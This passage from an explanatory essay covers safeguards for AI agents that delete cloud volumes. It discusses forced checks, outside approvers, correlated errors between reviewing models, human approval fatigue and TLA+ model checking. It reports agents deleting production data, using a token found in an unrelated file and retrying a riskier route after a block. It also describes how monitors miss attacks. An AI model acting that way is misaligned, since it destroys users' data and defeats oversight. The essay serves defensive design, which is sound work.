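The tool still has some use. If an agent tries to cancel an order without calling it first, Agent-C discards the cancellation, which gives the model another chance to ask the customer. Calling the tool also leaves a record that someone can later compare with the conversation.

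The shop could make the condition much stronger by removing `action_confirmed` from the agent's tools and having the harness call it when the customer clicks a button next to the order's details. The rule could stay the same, but an agent could no longer satisfy it without the customer.

### Twenty wrong deletions

An invented example shows how much the type of guard can matter. Suppose a company's agents would make 20 wrong deletions a year with no guards. In 15 of them, the agent doesn't check whether an application still needs the volume. In the other five, the agent misreads the task and picks the wrong volume, but no application is using that volume, so the check would find no problem.

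| Guard | Wrong deletions from a skipped check | Wrong deletions from a misread task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| `confirm` flag that the agent sets | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Forced check that the agent heeds | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Forced check, then an outside approver who catches 80% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

More generally, let *h* be the share of the 15 cases in which the agent heeds the result of the check, and *c* the share of the remaining mistakes that the approver catches. The number of wrong deletions left is

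(15(1 − *h*) + 5)(1 − *c*)

If the agent looks up the applications but ignores the answer a third of the time, *h* = 2/3, so 10 wrong deletions remain without an approver and 2 remain with an approver. The server can remove this weakness by looking up the applications itself and refusing the deletion if it finds any.

A forced backup wouldn't reduce any of these totals, because the agent would still delete the wrong volumes. But it would let the company restore all 20 if someone noticed the mistake before the backups were gone.

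The choice of guard also depends on how many mistakes come from each cause. With five skipped checks and 15 misread tasks, the forced check would leave 15 wrong deletions, and the approver would reduce them to three. A company should therefore find out why its agents have made mistakes before choosing a guard.

### Two keys and two people

Security researchers argued for an outside approver long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list separation of privilege as one of eight design principles. Where feasible, a mechanism should need two keys, with different programs, organisations or individuals responsible for each. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the mechanism protects. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only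 if two people both give the correct command. They credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applies to computers.

An interlock's benefit comes from having different parties control its conditions. If an agent can obtain both a backup token and an approval itself, one misunderstanding or malicious instruction can lead it to obtain both.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Such features may work well enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder consider it wrong to claim that they provide security. An interlock belongs in this category if one agent can complete every step alone. It is still worth including, because the deletions at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club all appear to have been mistakes.

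Mistake prevention is less dependable when an agent tries a riskier route after its first one fails. Anthropic reports an internal case in which this happened and Claude Code's auto mode blocked the second attempt.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. The record from `action_confirmed` could serve this purpose if someone compared it with what customers wrote. Saltzer and Schroeder note that computer systems rarely rely on this approach, partly because a clever attacker can undo the record. A record also helps only if someone discovers the breach in time. For a deleted volume, someone would have to find the false approval within seven days or restore the backup.

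The business equivalent is separation of duty, which David Clark and David Wilson brought into computer security in 1987. As *Commercial Security* explains, they argued that most commercial systems need correct data more than secret data, and that companies protect correctness by not letting one person carry out certain functions or sequences of functions alone. In an accounts office, a clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared. Companies can also check their data against something outside the computer, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse, much as a server can look for the backup instead of accepting a report that it exists.

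The volume service could apply the clerk's rule to agents by recording which account requested each deletion and refusing an approval from the same account. Two agents could then approve each other's deletions but not their own. However, the server can only tell accounts apart, not the agents using them, so an agent that can read the other account's password can act as both parties. This is a realistic risk, since the PocketOS agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file.

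Separation of duty is also less reliable when both agents are copies of the same model, because they can make the same mistake without any agreement between them, whereas the first clerk in the accounts office has to persuade the second to join in a fraud.

### Whether a second model counts

Saltzer and Schroeder allow different programs to hold the two keys, so a reviewing model with its own account can satisfy the formal requirement. The reviewer is less useful the more often it is wrong in the same cases as the agent.

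Suppose each of them misjudges a proportion *q* of deletions, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The chance that both are wrong about the same deletion is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

Dividing this by *q* gives the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer misses, so the share it catches is (1 − *q*)(1 − ρ). The table shows the result when *q* is 10%.

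| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Agent's errors that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |

The last two correlations come from research on forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters, and concludes that consulting all three models is only marginally more informative than consulting one. The result was almost the same after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, which left 414.

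These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a company reviewing deletions, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. A forecast is also a number, whereas an approval is a yes or a no, so the 21% in the table illustrates a strong correlation but doesn't predict how a particular reviewer would perform.

Multiple-choice questions allow a different test, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a good reason to choose a reviewer that differs in both. But agreement was also higher between more accurate models, so two strong models may share more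 of their remaining mistakes than two weak ones. Some of the agreement may occur simply because one wrong answer is closer to the truth than the others.

Even a different type of model may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. The two types made correlated errors, and moving to each vendor's higher tier didn't change this. The maker of one decision model warns that it may read negation and the scope of a statement too literally. Language models explicitly told to watch for both problems still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The causes are unclear and may include unstated conventions in the criteria or disagreement among the human raters. The comparison included only two decision models, so the result may not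 hold for others.

Giving the reviewer different information may help more than choosing a model from a different developer. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old analytics disk" and the agent chooses `vol-8`. A second model that reads the same request and list of volumes may well make the same choice. If it instead reads a report showing that the finance team created `vol-8` last month, it has evidence that the agent may never have considered. The reviewer also needs the user's original words, since an agent that has misread the task will probably describe it wrongly.

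A reviewing model can still be very good at recognising obvious danger. In Anthropic's test of the model that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). But the researchers had planted these commands, which were clearly dangerous, so the test didn't measure whether the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstandings. Those can lead to requests that look much more ordinary, such as a correctly written request to delete the wrong volume.

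Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave the same reviewer a harder test by trying synthetic attacks on it. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

### Whether a human approver counts

A person has different information from a model and probably makes different mistakes, but this helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

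The test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

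Anthropic also reports that its reviewing model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other two figures follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the model let through, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone, so adding a second party of a completely different kind made almost no difference in this test.

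Real owners may do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own data at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results when it made auto mode the default, so an independent repetition would be useful.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because the flagged sessions aren't a random sample and another model graded the harm.

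In the invented example, an approver who caught 80% of the last five mistakes left one. At the testers' average rate of 13.6%, about 4.3 would remain, and at the rate after 50 requests, nearly 4.8. Adding an approver therefore has little value until the company has some idea of what that person catches.

Fewer approval requests would probably help. If the company asks an owner only about production volumes, and its agents retire perhaps two a month, the owner has little chance to develop a habit of clicking "yes". Users push back on whole plans far more often than on single commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

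The form of the request also matters, because a message that reads "Delete `vol-8`?" invites the owner to accept the agent's choice. The server could instead show the owner a list of volumes with nothing selected, ask which one to delete, and refuse the deletion if the owner's answer differs from the agent's. With 40 volumes on the list, an owner who clicked at random would agree with the agent only 2.5% of the time. Choosing from the list would take the owner longer than pressing a button, which would be acceptable for a request that comes twice a month but too slow for one that comes 40 times a day.

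The company can also test its approvers with planted requests, as Anthropic did. The server could occasionally ask an owner to approve the deletion of a volume that is clearly still needed, but delete nothing whatever the answer. If the owner approves, the company learns, without losing any data, that its second key isn't working.

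## Can a workflow be checked for gaps before agents use it?

Each guard in a workflow can look correct even when some sequence of operations can still lose data. Testers usually find such a gap only if they think of that sequence. In model checking, a computer explores every state a described system can reach and looks for any that break a stated property. The table of eight lever positions in the railway example was a check of this kind, small enough to do by hand.

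The method suits agents because the description lets the caller try any operation at any time, so the engineer doesn't have to predict what a language model will do. If the property still holds, it holds whether the agent is careful, confused or following an attacker's instructions.

### The backup that lapses

A model checker needs a formal specification, a description precise enough for a program to analyse. The specification lists the system's variables, their starting values, and the condition and effect of each operation. A simple one for the volume service has two variables, the state of the volume (active, pending or deleted) and the state of its backup (absent, unverified or verified), which give nine combinations. It omits tokens, writes to the volume and the seven-day wait, but it allows the purge at any time while a deletion is pending, so it still covers a purge after seven days.

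Here is the specification in TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed. The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `#` means "is not equal to", and a variable name followed by an apostrophe means that variable's value after the step.

```
VARIABLES volume, backup

Init == volume = "active" /\ backup = "absent"

MakeBackup     == volume # "deleted" /\ backup = "absent"
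                  /\ backup' = "unverified" /\ UNCHANGED volume
VerifyBackup   == backup = "unverified"
                  /\ backup' = "verified" /\ UNCHANGED volume
DeleteBackup   == backup # "absent"
                  /\ backup' = "absent" /\ UNCHANGED volume
ScheduleDelete == volume = "active" /\ backup = "verified"
                  /\ volume' = "pending" /\ UNCHANGED backup
CancelDelete   == volume = "pending"
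                  /\ volume' = "active" /\ UNCHANGED backup
Purge          == volume = "pending"
                  /\ volume' = "deleted" /\ UNCHANGED backup

Next == MakeBackup \/ VerifyBackup \/ DeleteBackup
        \/ ScheduleDelete \/ CancelDelete \/ Purge

Safe == volume = "deleted" => backup = "verified"
```

Only `ScheduleDelete` has a protective guard. The other conditions rule out steps that make no sense, such as copying a volume that no longer exists. The last line is the property to check: if the volume is deleted, its backup is verified.

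TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, begins with the initial state, applies every operation possible there, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no new ones.

| Steps from the start | New states (volume, backup) | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | active, absent | Holds |
| 1 | active, unverified | Holds |
| 2 | active, verified | Holds |
| 3 | pending, verified | Holds |
| 4 | pending, absent; deleted, verified | Holds |
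| 5 | pending, unverified | Holds |
| 5 | deleted, absent | Broken |
| 6 | deleted, unverified | Broken |

All nine states are reachable, and two of them break the property. TLC normally stops at the first violation and prints the steps that led to it, for example `make_backup`, `verify_backup`, `schedule_delete`, `delete_backup`, `purge`. An agent could easily cause this by retiring a volume and then tidying up old backups, because the scheduled purge would then destroy the data. The guard on `schedule_delete` worked, but the condition it had checked stopped being true before the purge. The earlier comparison with a lever frame suggested the same gap, but TLC finds it without anyone having to think of it.

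To close the gap, the company can refuse all three backup operations unless the volume is active. In the specification, this means adding `volume = "active"` to each of them. Five states then remain: three with an active volume, one with a pending deletion and a verified backup, and one with a deleted volume and a verified backup. The property holds in all five. (TLC also reports by default any state in which nothing more can happen. A deleted volume is such a state here, so the engineer has to tell TLC that this ending is intended.)

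A narrower repair would refuse `delete_backup` only while a deletion is pending. TLC would still report a violation, because someone could delete the backup after the purge. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the company wants. `Safe` applies to every state after the deletion, so it forbids anyone ever to remove the last copy, whereas the API described earlier lets the volume's owner approve that. The company probably cares about the moment of the purge, which needs a different property:

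```
PurgeSafe == [][Purge => backup = "verified"]_<<volume, backup>>
```

This property means that every purge happens while a verified backup exists, and the narrower repair satisfies it. A model checker can't determine which of the two properties to use, but the engineer can at least see from the unwanted violation that they differ.

### Does every pending deletion end?

A service that never purged anything would satisfy both of these safety properties. The liveness property that every pending deletion eventually ends, either in a purge or in a cancellation, looks like this:

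```
PendingEnds == (volume = "pending") ~> (volume # "pending")
```

The symbol `~>` means "is always eventually followed by". TLC reports that the property fails, because nothing in the specification makes the clock run. The engineer has to add a fairness assumption that a purge eventually happens if it stays possible. The property then holds, and the company has learned that it depends on somebody restarting the clock's program after a crash. The property still allows two agents to schedule and cancel the same deletion forever, since each pending deletion ends.

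The two kinds of property can also conflict. Suppose the specification includes a disk failure that can destroy the backup at any time. The five-state design then breaks `PurgeSafe` after `make_backup`, `verify_backup`, `schedule_delete`, a disk failure and `purge`. Refusing agents' calls can't prevent this, because no agent caused the failure. The purge needs its own guard, which checks that the backup still exists. But with that guard, a volume whose backup is gone can stay pending indefinitely, which breaks `PendingEnds`. If the server only alerts a person, as in the earlier design, the liveness property depends on that person responding. Both properties hold if the server itself eventually cancels any deletion whose backup is missing.

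### Railway interlockings and the number of states

Railway engineers have checked interlockings in this way for decades. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 328 research papers from 1989 to 2020. About half of the papers used model checking, and about two fifths concerned interlockings.

Their main difficulty is the number of states, which can double with every additional yes-or-no variable. Even the five-state volume service has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combined states for ten volumes. If the volumes don't affect one another, an engineer can avoid this by checking just one, but the parts of a railway station do affect one another. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) notes that model checking can handle small interlockings but that the number of states becomes a problem for medium and large ones. *Towards the verification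 of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) reports that researchers in Italy tried to check the software for one station and found the model too big. They are now trying to verify the general rules from which each station's software comes.

Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2017), in *Formal modelling and verification of interlocking systems featuring sequential release*, combine two ways of avoiding a full search. The first, bounded model checking, looks only at runs up to a certain length. It turns the question into a logical formula and gives the formula to a SAT solver or a similar program, which searches for values that make it true. For a five-step violation in the volume service, the formula is

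Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(s₄, s₅) ∧ ¬Safe(s₅)

In the original design, this formula has a solution, which is the sequence that loses the data. The equivalent formula for four steps has no solution. This is a good way to find mistakes, but finding none within five steps doesn't rule out a violation in six.

Vu and colleagues therefore add induction. They prove that the property is true at the start and that no step can make it false, which covers runs of any length. This often requires a stronger property than the one the engineer cares about. In the repaired volume service, `Safe` alone isn't enough, because it is true when the volume is pending and the backup is absent, and a purge would then make it false. That state is unreachable, but an inductive proof doesn't take this into account. The proof works with the stronger statement

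volume ≠ active ⇒ backup = verified

The starting state satisfies this condition, and each of the six operations preserves it. The engineer can therefore check six operations instead of listing the states, and the same six checks cover any number of independent volumes. Vu and colleagues report that their method can verify Danish railway networks of industrial size.

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool that applies the inductive method to British interlockings. SafeCap checks 55 signalling principles, one of which is that points may move only if every track section over them is clear. A typical interlocking has around 2^2,000 potential states, but SafeCap only has to check each principle against each possible update. The largest of three recent projects in the paper had 112,560 updates, which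 meant about 6.2 million checks, and took 265 seconds. The smallest took three seconds.

By then engineers had used SafeCap on 26 interlockings. In six trials it consistently found the known errors, including some planted ones, in minutes rather than the weeks manual checking would take. The other 20 were live projects, where its findings included straightforward errors, arrangements that a later change could make unsafe, deliberate exceptions and false alarms. Iliasov and colleagues don't say how many there were of each, so it's hard to estimate how many dangerous errors manual checking would have missed. The railway was still using SafeCap alongside the manual checks.

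SafeCap checks an interlocking against engineers' established principles rather than trying to prove that trains never collide, because drivers sometimes pass red signals and some operations, such as coupling two trains, rely on people. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008), in *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, proved directly that the interlocking on a Paris Metro line prevents collisions and derailments. Such a proof still has to express those accidents in terms of the computer's input and output signals.

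The B method brings the proof closer to the code. Engineers start with an abstract specification and refine it in stages towards a program, proving that each stage preserves the previous stage's properties. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), from a company that makes tools for the method, the driverless Line 14 in Paris used more than 110,000 lines of B. That software controls the trains and is not an interlocking. For one deletion workflow, it is more reasonable to start with a short specification and a model checker.

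### TLA+ at Amazon

Cloud storage offers a closer precedent. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, describe using TLA+ on 10 large systems and give results for parts of four. Some specifications are in PlusCal, which is closer to an ordinary programming language and is translated into TLA+.

| Part of the system | Lines of specification | Result |
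|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed improvements |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first repair |
| DynamoDB (database), replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager, data structure | 223 | None found; a liveness bug missed |
| Internal lock manager, replication | 318 | 1 bug |

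EBS is the AWS service whose volumes can be deleted without a backup. TLC found three bugs in its design using a specification of only 102 lines.

A DynamoDB bug could have lost customers' data. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps, mixing failures and recoveries with other processing. The engineer had already written informal proofs and tested the code extensively with simulated failures. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), he was convinced that more of the same reviews and tests would not have found the bug. Engineers at all levels learned TLA+ well enough to get useful results in two or three weeks.

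These are Amazon's own accounts of systems that its engineers chose to specify, and nobody compared those systems with similar ones designed without TLA+. But the bugs were specific and serious, and some had already passed several reviews. TLC missed the bug in the lock manager because the engineers hadn't checked any liveness properties.

Brooker and Desai's later article, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming. Since 2019, Amazon has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send one another messages. Teams working on S3, EBS and DynamoDB have used it.

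### When the code differs from the specification

Colleagues most often asked Amazon's engineers how they knew that the code matched the verified design. The engineers answered, "we do not know." A programmer could specify the volume service perfectly and then forget one condition in the server.

Amazon now compares software with its specification while the software runs. Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a 2023 tool that checks whether the behaviour recorded in a system's logs is possible under its specification in P. A company with a much smaller system could turn the model checker's results into tests. It would run the five-step sequence on a test volume, with the wait shortened to a few seconds, and confirm that the server refuses `delete_backup`. It could also search the logs for any purge without a verified backup.

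Some research on agents similarly checks records of what an agent did. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) writes rules about tool calls in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order such as "before" and "eventually". It converts each recorded run into a small set of states and uses nuXmv, a model checker, to see whether the rules held. *AgentLTL* (2026) also checks agents' calls against a required procedure. Unlike a test of the answer alone, this can catch an agent that gives the right answer without making the required lookups.

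Checking a record covers only what happened on that occasion. An agent may complete a thousand runs without deleting a backup at the wrong time, and every record will look fine although the gap is still there. (Agent-C's solver also follows one run at a time, though it can stop a bad call before the call takes effect.)

*Agentproof* (2026) checks workflow graphs, which show an agent's steps and the permitted moves between them, before the workflow runs. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes workflows in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tests whether their steps are consistent with one another under stated assumptions. Workflows that passed did better than those that failed, by an average of 11.94% across five language models, on difficult programming problems and a set of questions about research papers. Workflows that pass may also be better designed in other ways, so this doesn't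 show how much the verification itself contributes. Using the results to revise the workflows improved performance on the programming problems by an average of 7.47%, which is somewhat better evidence that the check finds real weaknesses.

Unlike the TLA+ specification above, a graph of an agent's intended steps can show only that the plan makes sense if the agent follows it. The volume service also has to be safe when the agent departs from the plan, so its specification should describe what the server permits.

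### Specifications written by language models

Writing a specification takes skill, so companies may ask a language model to do it. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six language models written descriptions of 100 systems and running TLC on the specifications they produced. Each language model had one attempt per system and couldn't run TLC itself.

| Language model | Passed the check in TLC | Valid TLA+ |
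|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 89% |
| Three open models | 0% to 1% | 7% to 29% |

These language models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better. The test also required names to match a TLC settings file that the language models hadn't seen. Among the three strongest, 64% of the failures were valid specifications whose names didn't match. When Bisharat and colleagues supplied the names, the best result rose from 16% to 26%. Difficulty had a larger effect. The three strongest language models together passed 25% of the basic systems but only 2% of the intermediate and advanced ones.

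The specifications that passed are more worrying for a company that relies on the result. Of the 30 that the three strongest language models produced, nine never left their starting state, so nothing could go wrong in them, and another nine checked only that each variable held a value of the right type. The other 12 checked something about how the system behaves.

A small slip could give the volume service the same fault. If the guard on `ScheduleDelete` required the backup to be "Verified" with a capital letter, the condition would never be true. No volume could become pending, TLC would explore three states, and `Safe` would hold in all of them. TLC would report no error, but an engineer who expected five states would notice the fault.

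Bisharat and colleagues also tried to detect empty passes by replacing the property with `TRUE` and running TLC again. They counted a pass as meaningful only if the new check failed, and just five of the 30 qualified. This result is hard to interpret because a specification that satisfies a real property would normally satisfy `TRUE` as well. Damaging the design while keeping the property is more informative. For example, if an engineer removes the guard from `ScheduleDelete` and TLC still reports no violation, the check isn't testing that guard.

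*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) points out that a valid specification can also describe the wrong behaviour because it omits a fairness assumption or has a condition that is too weak. Someone who knows the service therefore has to read it. Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can translate written policies into Agent-C's rules, which would save much of the work. The company should still replay correct past changes against the translated rules, because one translation of the airline policy blocked some correct changes.

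Language models may be more dependable when they write proofs, because another program can check the result. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex the tools to prove properties of existing TLA+ specifications. In one example, an agent must prove that two computers never use a shared resource at the same time. It proposes a stronger statement for an inductive proof, uses TLC to find cases where the statement fails, and revises it. The final proof must pass a separate proof checker, so a mistaken proof should fail, but the checker will still accept a correct proof of a property that is too weak.

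### Routes that nobody specified

The five-state specification passes its check, but the volume service could still lose data if an application writes to the volume while a deletion is pending. The specification doesn't include writes, so TLC can't check what happens when one occurs. The engineer could add a yes-or-no variable for whether the backup matches the volume, and a write operation that sets it to "no". This at most doubles the number of combinations, from 9 to 18, and avoids storing version numbers, which can grow without limit. TLC would then report the data loss unless the specification also made the volume read-only at the right time.

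An operation missing from the specification is harder to notice. A specification of Railway's dashboard would have passed, because immediate deletion was possible only through the API. If an engineer adds the old `delete_volume` operation to the volume service's specification, TLC finds a violation after one step, but the engineer has to know that the operation exists. The list of operations should therefore come from the server's code and the permissions on the agents' credentials, since a design document may describe only the intended route.

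Even a complete list of operations doesn't include what the user intended, so an agent can delete `vol-8` instead of `vol-7` without leaving the states that the company has declared safe.
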